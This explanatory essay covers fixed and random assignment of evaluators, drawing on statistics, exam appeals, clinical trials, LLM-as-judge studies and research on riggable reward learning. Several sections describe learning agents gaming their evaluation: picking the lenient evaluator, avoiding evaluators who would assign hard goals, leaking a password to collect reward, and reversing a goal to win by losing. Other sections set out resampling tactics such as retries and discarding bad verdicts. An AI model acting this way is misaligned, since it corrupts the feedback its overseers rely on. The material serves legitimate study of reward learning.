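# Fixed and random assignment of evaluators: what they guarantee, and how resampling undoes it

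## Who judges, and who decides who judges

Evaluator assignment determines whose judgment counts when several people or models could judge the same thing. It matters wherever one party needs a verdict from another, as when a pupil needs a mark, a litigant needs a ruling, or an AI system in training needs ratings of its answers to learn what it should do. Evaluators differ, so the outcome depends partly on who judges. A rule that names one evaluator in advance, or draws one at random, stops the party being judged from controlling that part of the outcome. This protection is complete while the assignment stands, but a chance to ask for another judgment can undo it.

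*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who is choosing between banking and medicine. The child may ask either parent and will treat the answer as final. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking then teaches the child nothing, because the choice of parent already determines the answer. The paper also makes banking the easier goal, worth 10 units of reward against 1 for medicine, so a child who wants reward will ask the mother regardless of the merits of medicine. The child stands for a machine that learns its goal from people while already acting on it. The problem arises only when the evaluators disagree and the agent has some say over which of them answers.

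### A verdict in four parts

An evaluator, human or machine, looks at an item (an essay, a plan, a lawsuit, an AI model) and returns a verdict *y*. The verdict is the sum of four quantities:

*y = v + c + b + e*

When a teacher marks a school essay out of 20, the true value *v* is the mark the essay deserves or, more generally, whatever the verdict ought to measure. The shared error *c* is common to every evaluator in the pool. If all the teachers in the school give an extra mark for length, changing the teacher will not remove it. Leniency *b* is how far one teacher's marks lie above or below the pool's average, so a strict teacher has a negative *b*, and the leniencies of the whole pool sum to zero. Noise *e* is whatever changes when the same teacher marks the same essay again. A long essay that deserves 12 might get 12 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 14 from a lenient teacher in a bad mood.

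"Noise" often has a wider sense than this. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, covers inconsistency of every kind. It describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm, received very different quotes, and took the business to a competitor. The gap could have come from a lasting difference between the offices (*b*) or from chance factors that day (*e*), and one pair of quotes is not enough to separate the two. The distinction matters here because an agent can learn who is lenient and act on it, but can exploit *e* only by asking more than once.

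Educational measurement has long used models of this type. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to ratings of text summaries by people and large language models. In it, the log-odds that a rater gives one grade rather than the grade below equal the summary's quality minus the rater's severity (leniency with the sign reversed), minus terms for the criterion and for the difficulty of that step. The equation has no term for shared error. A mistake that every rater makes about a summary cannot be distinguished from a difference in its quality using ratings alone, so estimating *c* requires a standard from outside the pool.

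*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used human marks as a rough version of such a standard. Twelve language models each marked the same 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Compared with the human marks, the most lenient model averaged 30 points higher, the strictest 189 points lower, and the twelve together about 88 points lower. If the human marks are treated as the true values, *c* is about −88, and leniency ranges from about +118 to −101. This estimate of *c* is uncertain because the human marks came from online correction platforms and contain errors of their own, but the 219-point gap between the most lenient and the strictest model does not depend on them.

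A fixed *b* for each evaluator is a simplification, because an evaluator's leniency can vary with the item. Sunkavalli found that, relative to a human rater, the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of four sets of English essays, and harsher on weak essays than on strong ones in another. Where leniency varies, *b* means the evaluator's leniency towards that item.

### Expected value, bias and variance

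The standard example will be five evaluators with leniencies of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Suppose a fair draw picks one of them. The expected value of the drawn leniency is its long-run average, calculated by multiplying each possible leniency by its probability and adding the results. Here it is (−2 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 0. A single draw can differ from the expected value, and with some other sets of leniencies, no draw could equal it.

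Bias is the gap between the expected verdict and the true value. The blogger Jason Collins explains it with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased, and one that shows a different weight each time you step on it is noisy. Averaging many readings reduces the noise but doesn't remove the four-kilogram bias.

Variance measures how widely results scatter around their expected value. It is the average of their squared distances from that value, which for the five leniencies is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.4 and describes a typical distance in the same units as the verdict. An unbiased draw can still treat a particular person badly. Someone who draws the evaluator at −2 loses two points and isn't compensated if the next person gains two.

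Variances from independent sources add up, so the total variance in a set of marks can be divided among those sources. In the Brazilian data, differences between the essays accounted for 56.7% of the total, and differences between the essay questions for 3.5%. General differences in severity between the models accounted for 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from particular models marking particular essays more harshly or leniently than usual, and 1.0% from the same effect on particular questions. For a pupil with one essay, these last three sources all belong in *b*, because asking the same model again does not remove them. Together they account for about a third of the variance. The remaining 7.8% is variation between repeated markings by the same model. Averaging repeated calls to one model reduces only this last share, so in Sunkavalli's phrase it "sharpens a biased number". Some of that share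 came from the sampling temperature Sunkavalli chose, a setting that governs how much chance enters a model's output.

Trained human markers can differ much less in severity than the models do. On the English essays, the two trained raters of each set differed in average severity by no more than 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient models on the panel differed by 15–33%. Eleven models will naturally spread wider than two people, but after allowing for this, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much. But training does not always produce agreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an answer in the Thai bar exam to which three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, so the choice of examiner could have made a difference of up to seven marks. It was the most divisive of the contested answers that the study examined, and the dispute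 was over a point that the regulations did not cover.

### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the agent seeking the verdict chooses the evaluator. An agent that knows the leniencies of the five evaluators in the pool and is free to choose among them gets +2 on every item, good or bad.

People sometimes have good reasons to give a machine this choice. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) describes a system that learns what people want and decides when to ask a human teacher, and which one. Teachers differ in expertise, reliability and cost, and the system learned better than the simpler methods in the comparison because it took these differences into account. The choice there serves accuracy, but it becomes a problem when the agent gains more from one answer than from another, as the child does, because the agent can then use the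 choice to get the answer it prefers.

Fixed assignment names one evaluator in advance. In the family example, the rule might be that only the mother's answer counts, whichever parent the child asks. The mother may be wrong, and the child may dislike her answer, but the child can no longer choose between "banker" and "doctor" by choosing whom to ask.

Random assignment draws the evaluator by chance from a stated pool. In the family example, a coin toss would decide which parent judges. With five evaluators, each might have a one-in-five chance of being drawn. The agent may know how lenient each one is, but it cannot know which one it will get.

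### What commitment requires

Fixed and random assignment both count as committed only if someone settles the rule before any verdict exists, the agent cannot affect the draw, and the verdict drawn is the one used.

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate why a goal should be settled early. A machine told to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that goal, but a machine told to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. An assignment rule has the same weakness if it is still undecided when verdicts start to arrive, because by then the agent knows which evaluator it would prefer and has a reason to press for a rule that selects that one.

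Medicine has the most experience with protecting random assignment from people who have a stake in the result. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment. A doctor who steered healthier patients towards the new treatment would make it look better than it is. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting such trials, therefore calls for the sequence of assignments to be unpredictable and hidden from the staff who enrol patients. Alternating between treatments or assigning them by date of birth is not random, since anyone can work out what comes next. A doctor who knows the next assignment can influence who gets the new treatment without changing the sequence, by turning away one patient and waiting for another.

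Trials with inadequate or unclear concealment reported larger treatment effects than trials that described adequate concealment. Comparisons between trials cannot prove that concealment alone made the difference, but one would expect a difference in this direction if staff were using what they knew about upcoming assignments. When evaluators are assigned, "unable to affect the draw" has to include being unable to foresee it, because an agent that can see whose turn is next can decide whether to submit its item now.

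*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guideline for trial protocols, adds that the sequence should stay hidden until assignment "irreversibly occurs". Many trials have kept assignments in sealed envelopes, but this method fails if staff can open an envelope and reseal it. Similarly, if an agent can see a verdict, set it aside and draw another, even a fair draw no longer determines which verdict counts.

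### Four ways back to selection

An agent under a committed assignment can regain some of the choice it lost in four ways. It can retry after an unwelcome verdict, submitting the item to a new evaluator or to the same one again. It can appeal only the unwelcome verdicts, asking for a further verdict to replace each one. It can hold the item back until a lenient evaluator is on duty. It can also collect several verdicts and report only the favourable ones.

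All four are forms of resampling, and how much each helps the agent depends on the number of draws and on what the agent can see. Retries, appeals and discarding do not require the agent to know in advance who is lenient, because the verdicts provide that information.

School exams in England are an everyday example of appeal. *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), a statistical release from the exam regulator Ofqual, reports that schools challenged 243,150 grades from the summer 2025 exams at GCSE, the qualification that most pupils take at 16. Of these, 24.1% went up and less than 0.1% went down. Schools most often challenged a grade 3, one below the grade 4 that many courses and skilled jobs require.

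Schools ask for reviews where they suspect that a mark is too low, so even flawless reviews would mostly raise grades. Such lopsided figures therefore do not prove that reviewers were generous. About three in ten changes to marks on individual GCSE papers were downward, though very few of these lowered the pupil's grade.

Ofqual had tried to separate correction from a second draw some years earlier. Since 2016, reviewers may change a mark only if the original marking contained an error, not because their opinion differs. Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) explains that inconsistent reviewing had given those who asked for a review an unfair advantage, and reports that in a clear majority of the changed marks it sampled, examiners had corrected only errors. In the verdict model, the rule allows a review to move a mark towards *v* but not to draw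 *b* and *e* again. The rule does not affect who asks for a review. Schools have little reason to challenge a grade that is too high, so most errors in the pupil's favour remain uncorrected. Schools Week reported that 99% of the grades changed in 2016, the first year of the rule, went up.

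## What a committed assignment guarantees

Under a committed assignment, the agent cannot change the probability that any given evaluator will judge its item. A random draw therefore makes leniency zero on average, though it adds variance. A fixed evaluator leaves a constant error without adding variance. Which assignment is more accurate depends on whether the verdicts are used to measure a level, such as a school's average mark, or a difference, such as the gap between two essays.

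### Why a random draw is unbiased

Take one item and a pool of *m* evaluators, whose leniencies towards that item are *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₘ. If *p*₁ is the probability that the first evaluator judges the item, *p*₂ the probability for the second, and so on, the expected verdict is

*v + c + p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … + pₘbₘ*

The true value *v* and the shared error *c* do not depend on who judges, and noise has an expected value of zero. A fair draw that is independent of the item picks each of the *m* evaluators with probability 1/*m*, so the expected leniency is (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₘ)/*m*. Leniencies sum to zero, so the expected verdict is *v + c*, the average verdict of the whole pool.

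The proof uses independence when it replaces each probability with 1/*m*. These are the probabilities for this particular item, so giving every evaluator an equal share of the work is not enough. Suppose two teachers with leniencies of +1 and −1 each mark half of a school's essays, but the office sends the weak essays to the lenient teacher and the strong ones to the strict teacher. Average leniency across the school is still zero, but every weak essay gains a mark and every strong one loses a mark.

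Partial control over the assignment also breaks the result. In the standard pool of five, an agent that raises its chance of getting the +2 evaluator from 20% to 40%, with the other four equally likely, gains half a point on average. The same step of the proof fails if the agent can keep the better of two verdicts, because a lenient evaluator's verdict is then more likely to count.

Survey statisticians use the same argument to justify random samples. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) gives the classical theorem that if every sample of a given size from a list of numbers is equally likely, the expected value of the sample's average is the average of the whole list. This is design-based inference, in which the probabilities come from the procedure for drawing the sample and not from a model of the population. Applied to evaluators, the argument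 holds whatever the pattern of their leniencies, but it requires knowing the odds of the draw. The statistician Jerzy Neyman (1934) wrote in a footnote that there is "no room for probabilities" where there is no random variation.

An assignment that looks haphazard may not be random. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) searched the hearing calendar of Philadelphia's eviction court for groups of cases within which the choice of judge might be as good as random. The usable groups covered only 28.6% of the eligible cases and had about three judges each. Even within these groups, checks for differences the judges could not have caused gave only moderate reassurance, and the paper advises against treating the assignment as cleanly random.

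### The constant error of a fixed evaluator

Fixed assignment gives one evaluator probability 1 and the others probability 0. If the rule names evaluator *f*, the expected verdict is *v + c + b*_f. Choosing the evaluator adds no variance, so repeated verdicts on an item differ only through noise. However, the rule does not ensure that *b*_f is small.

A constant error can be corrected. Sunkavalli found that comparing a model's marks with human marks on 30–100 essays was enough to remove most of the correctable error. In the worst case, the share of essays that a model wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. The correction did not remove disagreements about particular essays.

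The guarantee also lasts only as long as the evaluator stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1000. A school that upgraded its marking model could mistake such a shift for a sudden decline in its pupils' writing. A rule that names a model should therefore name the version too, although that version may not stay available, as one provider withdrew access to a version during the study. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

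Looking for an evaluator whose leniency is already close to zero resembles "purposive selection", in which survey statisticians chose districts whose averages on known characteristics matched those of the whole country. Neyman pointed out that this method assumed a straight-line relationship between the known characteristic and the one under study. According to Brewer's history of survey sampling, the International Statistical Institute accepted both random and purposive samples in 1925, but randomisation steadily became the norm over the next two decades.

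Choosing an "average" evaluator likewise assumes that past leniency predicts leniency towards new items. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge one another's work on two benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, but one of the harshest on MindEval, which simulates therapy sessions. A random draw is unbiased on both benchmarks without anyone having to predict how lenient each judge will be.

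### How much variance the draw adds

Let *s*² be the variance of leniency across the pool and σ² the variance of the noise. A verdict from one randomly drawn evaluator has variance *s*² + σ². In the standard pool *s*² is 2, so if σ² is 1, the total variance is 3.

Averaging several evaluators reduces this. Suppose the rule draws *k* different evaluators from the *m* in the pool, and let *q* be the covariance between two of their leniencies, which here is the average product of the two. To find *q*, imagine drawing the entire pool. The leniencies then always sum to zero, so the variance of the sum is zero:

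*ms² + m(m − 1)q = 0*, which gives *q = −s²/(m − 1)*

The covariance is negative because drawing a lenient evaluator leaves a stricter group for the next draw. The average of *k* leniencies has variance

*(1/k²)[ks² + k(k − 1)q] = (s²/k)(m − k)/(m − 1)*

Zhu and colleagues prove the same formula by a longer route. Noise is independent from one verdict to the next, so it contributes σ²/*k*. For the standard pool the results are:

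| Evaluators averaged | Variance from leniency | Variance from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Adding a second evaluator makes the largest difference. If the same evaluator could be drawn twice, two draws would only halve the leniency variance, to 1. When all five evaluators judge, none of the variance comes from who was selected, so only noise remains.

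That zero holds only when the pool of five evaluators is the standard. If the five stand in for a larger group who might have judged instead, averaging all of them still leaves doubt about what the larger group would have decided. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes this doubt in its uncertainty estimates. When the question concerned only a fixed panel, its intervals were too wide and contained the correct value 99–100% of the time.

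### Measuring a level

Now suppose that the verdicts on *N* items go into an average, and the aim is to estimate what the whole pool would have given. Mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, puts the two schemes on the same scale:

- One fixed evaluator for every item: *b*_f² + σ²/*N*
- A fresh random draw for each item: (*s*² + σ²)/*N*

With 100 essays, the error is 1.01 for a fixed evaluator at +1 and 0.03 for random draws. Adding more essays would bring the error for random draws closer to zero, but the fixed evaluator's error would stay above 1. For a single essay, the fixed evaluator is more accurate, with an error of 2 against 3. Random draws are more accurate once *N* exceeds *s*²/*b*_f², which is 2 for this evaluator. A fixed evaluator at exactly 0 would always be more accurate than random draws, but someone would have to know which evaluator that was.

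The number of draws matters, not just the number of items. Randomly picking one evaluator to judge everything is unbiased before the draw, but the leniency variance stays at *s*² however many items there are. Zhu and colleagues found that when one randomly chosen model judged the answers to all 80 MT-Bench questions, the choice of judge contributed 0.95 to the variance of the average score of Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of the five models, while all other sources together contributed 0.04.

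Rotation does even better, because the evaluators' constant leniencies cancel exactly if the five take turns and each judges the same number of items. With five verdicts per question, rotation reduced the variance on MT-Bench by about 27–40% compared with fresh random draws. Zhu and colleagues shuffle the questions first so that the rotation does not line up with the subject matter. If an agent submits the items, the order must also stay hidden from it.

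### Comparing two options

The ranking reverses when the aim is to compare two items. If the same evaluator judges both and is equally lenient towards each, that leniency cancels:

*(v₁ + b + e₁) − (v₂ + b + e₂) = v₁ − v₂ + e₁ − e₂*

The shared error also cancels if it is the same for both items. Only the two noise terms then add variance, so with a noise variance of 1 the difference has a variance of 2. If each item's evaluator is drawn independently, leniency adds a variance of 2 per item, and the total is 6. Requiring two different evaluators raises it to 7, because their leniencies then tend to lie on opposite sides of the average.

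The evaluator can be fixed in advance or drawn by chance, as long as the same one judges both items. For a single comparison, sharing an evaluator gives lower variance than independent draws whenever an evaluator who is lenient towards one item tends to be lenient towards the other. If *r* is the correlation between the two leniencies, and each has variance *s*², the difference between the two scores has variance 2*s*²(1 − *r*) + 2σ². In the standard pool, this variance is 2 when *r* is 1, 4 when it is 0.5, and 6 when it is 0.

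Estimates of how constant an evaluator's leniency is vary widely. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), people and two kinds of machine scored teachers' answers on two tasks. General differences in severity had 31 and 49 times the variance of differences specific to a scenario, so most of the leniency would cancel when one evaluator scores both answers being compared. By contrast, the variance shares in Sunkavalli's Brazilian data imply a correlation of only about 0.55 between a model's leniencies towards two essays on the same question, so using one model for both would remove only a little over half of the leniency variance.

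Leniency may also depend on whose work the evaluator is judging. On MT-Bench, Gemini's answers scored 2.7 points higher than Qwen's when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, but the two tied when Qwen was the judge. Zhu and colleagues then tested how often each scheme's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's, with five verdicts per question. The top models differed in 51% of trials with a single judge for everything, 33% with random draws and 20% with rotation. A single evaluator that favours one of the contestants biases the comparison, and adding more questions will not remove that bias.

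When two systems answer many questions, it is better to draw a new evaluator, either a person or a model, for each question and have that evaluator judge both answers. The evaluator's general leniency then cancels within each question. Individual evaluators' preferences for one system average out across questions, but any preference shared by the whole pool remains.

### Drawing from a qualified pool

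Random assignment need not waste expertise, because the draw can be limited to qualified evaluators. A conference can draw the reviewers of a paper on auction theory from people who know the subject, so that it doesn't go to a specialist in computer vision. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) describes how the US Patent Office first classifies each application by technology, which determines the group of specialist examiners that will handle it. Within the group, assignment is effectively random among the examiners working there at the time.

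Such a draw need not lower match quality if the specialists are interchangeable. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small conference with two subject areas, where reviewers within an area suit all its papers equally well. Drawing at random within each area then gives the same match quality as the best deterministic assignment.

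Some specialists suit a paper better than others, so conferences have to give up some match quality to get randomness. One method, which the AI conference AAAI has used several times, caps the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, tested this method on four datasets with a cap of 90%, and match quality was 0.1–0.8% below the best achievable. With their own method it was 1.8–3.5% below, partly because that method also promotes geographical variety and separates co-authors.

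These losses in match quality are small, but a reviewer with a 90% chance of getting a friend's paper can still be fairly confident of getting it. Xu and colleagues gave up 5% of match quality on data from another conference, and the most likely reviewer for an average paper still had an 87% chance of getting it. Giving several reviewers an equal chance would probably reduce match quality much more where good matches are scarce. The figures also measure predicted suitability, based on sources such as subject areas and the text of past work, not the quality of the resulting reviews.

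Restricting the pool also changes what the draw is unbiased for. Suppose only the evaluators at −2 and −1 in the standard pool can judge essays on statistics. A draw between them has a variance of 0.25, but its expected leniency relative to the full pool is −1.5. Their average is closer to the true value if they are stricter because they notice mistakes that the others miss, but if they are strict out of habit, the restriction has added an error to every statistics essay's score.

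The other three evaluators average +1, so an essay gains 2.5 points on average if it is classified as something other than statistics. An agent that can influence the classification, perhaps by changing the title, can again partly choose its evaluator. Reviewers can exploit the sorting too. Xu and colleagues describe some who misstated their expertise or interests to get papers by authors they were colluding with. The classification therefore needs as much protection as the draw.

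When several evaluators judge each item, drawing them from separate groups can make the result more precise. This is stratified sampling, which Neyman considered more accurate and easier to carry out than drawing from the whole population. In the standard pool, one evaluator could come from the strict pair and one from the other three, with weights of 2/5 and 3/5 to match the group sizes. Their weighted leniency still has an expected value of zero, but its variance is 0.28, compared with 0.75 for two evaluators drawn from the whole pool. The gain comes from the difference in leniency between the groups.

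### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not extend to single cases, which evaluators can decide very differently. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from a non-profit project that collects US court data, reports that one judge in San Francisco granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. Some of that gap may arise because the judges heard different kinds of cases. But if even half of it is due to leniency, the choice of judge can matter more to an applicant than the evidence does.

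Commitment also does not remove the error that evaluators in the pool share. Whoever controls who is in the pool can change that error without touching the draw. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that in two years 279 immigration judges left or lost their jobs, out of a bench that had numbered 735, and the government appointed many new ones. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021–2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. By June 2026 the courts were denying 94% of asylum cases. Policy and the mix of cases also affect these rates, but even a perfectly random choice of judge would not have protected applicants from a change in the bench as a whole.

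Committing to an assignment doesn't stop the agent from influencing the evaluator who is chosen. An agent that can persuade any evaluator to add three points will get *v + c* + 3 on average under a random draw, and three points more than usual from a fixed evaluator. The child who must ask the mother can still spend the week before telling her how miserable doctors are.

Random assignment protects better than fixed assignment against people tailoring an item to its evaluator. If pupils know that one teacher will mark every essay and that this teacher likes Latin quotations, they will learn to supply them. Under a random draw, a feature that pleases one teacher more than the average must please others less than the average, because the teachers' leniencies towards any given essay sum to zero. Tailoring can then raise the expected mark only by making the essay better or by exploiting an error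 that the whole pool shares, such as giving extra marks for length. This protection holds only if pupils finish their essays before they learn who will mark them.

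## What commitment means for an agent that learns its own goal

Like the child choosing between banking and medicine, a machine that learns its goal from people benefits if they give it an easy one. Armstrong and colleagues give two definitions that separate learning a goal from choosing one. A fixed evaluator meets the stricter definition, as does a random draw that the agent cannot change. If the agent can swap the draw's outcome, the draw may meet only the weaker definition, and if the agent can repeat the draw, it may meet neither.

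### From a record of events to a goal

In the paper's model, an agent acts and observes for a fixed number of steps, and the complete record of its actions and observations is a history. A reward function gives every complete history a score, so each reward function represents a possible goal. A learning process states how probable each reward function *R* is after each history *h*:

*P(R | h)*

This definition is broad enough to cover both a machine that asks people what they want and one that writes down its own goal and then reads it.

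The child who asks a parent for career advice has four possible histories, because either parent can answer "banker" or "doctor". The learning process assigns the banker goal after "banker" and the doctor goal after "doctor", whichever parent says it. As before, the banker goal yields 10 and the doctor goal yields 1. The child also has beliefs about the environment, which here means the pair of answers the parents would give if asked.

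A learning process is unriggable if no policy (a plan for choosing actions) changes the expected reward function. Let *e(h)* be the average of the possible reward functions after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities. Unriggability requires the sum

*Σ P(h | g, π) e(h)*

to be the same for every policy *π*, where *g* is whatever has happened so far and the sum runs over the complete histories that could follow. The expected goal is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. An agent that gives each of two goals a 50% chance may later become certain of one, but nothing it does can make the banker goal the likelier result.

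Armstrong's post *Learning and manipulating learning* relates this to conservation of expected evidence, the principle that nobody can expect an honest investigation to move their beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose a coin has already landed, unseen, and its face determines a machine's goal. The machine starts at 50–50 between two goals, and looking at the coin will make it certain of one or the other, with equal chances. Looking reduces the variance of its belief from 1/4 to 0 but doesn't change the expectation. Turning the coin to heads does change the expectation, so a process that lets the machine do this is riggable.

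The stricter condition, uninfluenceability, requires the goal to depend only on the environment. There must be a rule that assigns goals, or probabilities of goals, to each possible environment *μ* without reference to the agent's actions. What the agent believes about its goal must then follow from what it believes about the environment:

*P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)*

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the agent's expected goal is a weighted sum of its beliefs about the environment, and it cannot expect evidence to shift those beliefs in a chosen direction.

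### Three beliefs about the parents

The same rule for learning from parents can satisfy both definitions, just one, or neither, depending on what the child believes about the answers.

| The child's belief | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
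| Each parent answers independently, with equal chances | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child can ask either one to learn which of two worlds it lives in. The choice of parent affects how the child learns the goal, but not the goal itself.

Independent parents give the same expected rewards, but no rule can now assign a goal to each environment. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" thinks this world and the one where both say "banker" are equally likely, yet is certain of the banker goal. That certainty is the average of the banker goal's probabilities in the two worlds, which can equal 1 only if both are 1, so the rule would have to assign the banker goal to the mixed world. By the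 same reasoning, a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" requires the rule to assign the doctor goal to the mixed world, which is a contradiction. The goal in the mixed world depends on whom the child asks, and the child doesn't know which parent would lead to which goal.

When the child knows what each parent will say, and that they disagree, choosing a parent amounts to choosing a goal. Armstrong's *Rigging is a form of wireheading* groups this with wireheading, in which a machine interferes with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. In the post's example, a bot is rewarded for admitting forum users who have a right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. The bot therefore has a reason to tell users the password and then ask them for it.

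A riggable process can even make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 unit, whichever goal turns out to be right. Asking the father would then be better by 1 unit for both a banker and a doctor. The child still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after the father's answer. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way, and that for any riggable process, some reassignment of the goals would lead the agent to do so.

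### What the agents learned to do

The paper tests these cases in a grid of 12 squares. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 if the goal is banking, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if the goal is medicine, and every step subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent visits sets its goal, and an agent that visits neither keeps half of each goal.

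Armstrong and colleagues compared a standard agent, which took its goal from the first parent it visited, with one whose goal was always whatever the mother would say. The agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Every setup was run 1,000 times.

When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", both agents ended up at the money. The second agent went straight there and earned a reward of 9.9. The standard agent already knew what the mother would say, but her answer would become its goal only if it visited her, so it walked to her first and earned 9.5.

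When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoided them, because a visit would have replaced its half-and-half goal with the doctor goal, which offers little reward. It went directly to the money and scored 4.9 under the half-and-half goal, with 5 from half the banker reward minus 0.1 for the step. Under the doctor goal, which either parent would have given it, the agent scored −0.1. The second agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

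The case with two certain "doctor" answers shows that a process can be riggable even when the evaluators agree, because the agent can still choose whether to receive an answer. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a similar case with two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. A machine will adopt the truthful guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard that is. If it is 98% sure and expects the answer to give it a difficult goal, it has a reason to stop investigating. A cruder rule that accepts the first guard's answer, truthful or not, gives it no such reason. Identifying the right evaluator more carefully can therefore make a process easier to manipulate if the agent controls the identification.

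When the parents answered independently, the standard agent asked the father because he was nearer, and expected to earn 5.2. The second agent made the longer trip to the mother and expected to earn 5.0. Scored against the mother's answer, which the paper treats as correct, the standard agent averaged only 2.45. Its average was 5.2 when the parents agreed and −0.3 when they disagreed. When the parents were certain to agree, both agents asked the father and earned 5.2.

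These experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it. The agent has only 36 states, and anyone can work out the best routes by hand. The runs show that an ordinary learning algorithm learns to make the pointless trip and to refuse to ask, without anyone programming either behaviour. They don't show how often a system trained in a richer setting would learn similar policies.

### The counterfactual remedy fixes the mother as evaluator

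Armstrong and colleagues offer a general method for making a learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent pursues the goal it would have learned by following that policy, whatever it actually does. In the paper's envelope example, the machine is now told to pursue the goal that somebody would have written if nobody had turned the machine on. The machine can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what the other person would have written.

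In the grid, the default policy was to walk east three times, which leads to the mother. The rule therefore reduces to "the mother's answer is correct", which is a fixed assignment. The rule helped in the experiments because of this commitment. The agent no longer needed to visit the mother if it could predict her answer, and it could not avoid her answer by staying away.

The remedy does not make the mother a better judge. If the father's answers were correct, the agent that followed the mother would average 5.0 when the parents agreed and −0.5 when they disagreed, or 2.25 overall. This is slightly worse than the 2.45 averaged by the agent that asked the wrong parent in the experiment, because the mother is farther away. Choosing a default policy therefore means choosing an evaluator, along with any constant error in that evaluator's answers.

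### Where a random draw fits

Random assignment also meets the stricter definition if the draw counts as part of the environment. Suppose the coin toss picks the parent before the child does anything. The environment then consists of the mother's answer, the father's answer and the result of the toss. Together these determine the goal, so the child cannot influence it.

Even if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", its expected reward before it sees the coin is 5.5, compared with 10 if it could choose which parent to ask. Refusing to ask doesn't help either, because the answer of the parent selected by the coin sets the goal whether or not the child hears it.

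The agent should learn the result of the toss. If the rule instead gives each parent's answer a weight of one half, a child whose parents disagree has a goal that is half banking and half medicine. In the grid it would always go for the money, as the agent that avoided both parents did, and the father's answer would never affect its behaviour. If the child can see how the coin lands, it becomes either a banker or a doctor, with equal probability.

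A random draw is less secure if the agent can swap the outcomes, even if the agent must decide before seeing the result. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with chess. A coin toss decides whether a machine plays White or Black, and the machine is supposed to win with the side it gets. Before the toss, it may take an action that reverses its goal but not its side. Either way, its goal is equally likely to reward a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But with the reversal, the machine always earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

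The expectation does not capture which goals occur in which circumstances. Similarly, the probability of drawing each evaluator can fail to capture which items they mark. Suppose a coin toss gives a pupil either a poetry essay and teacher A, or a prose essay and teacher B. Teacher A marks poetry one point too low and prose one point too high, and teacher B does the reverse. A pupil who can swap the teachers before the toss gains two points whichever way the coin lands, although each teacher still has a 50% chance of marking the essay. The teacher drawn depends on the essay, as in the school whose office sent weak essays to the lenient teacher.

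The paper also proves a partial converse, though it narrows this gap less than it may appear to. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. But processes with the same expected reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, so under the uninfluenceable process the chess machine would still reverse its goal and lose on purpose. The construction can also assign an environment a goal that the agent can't influence but that nobody intended. With independent parents, for example, a world where both say "banker" gets one and a half times the banker goal minus half the doctor goal.

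### Why the first answer has to bind

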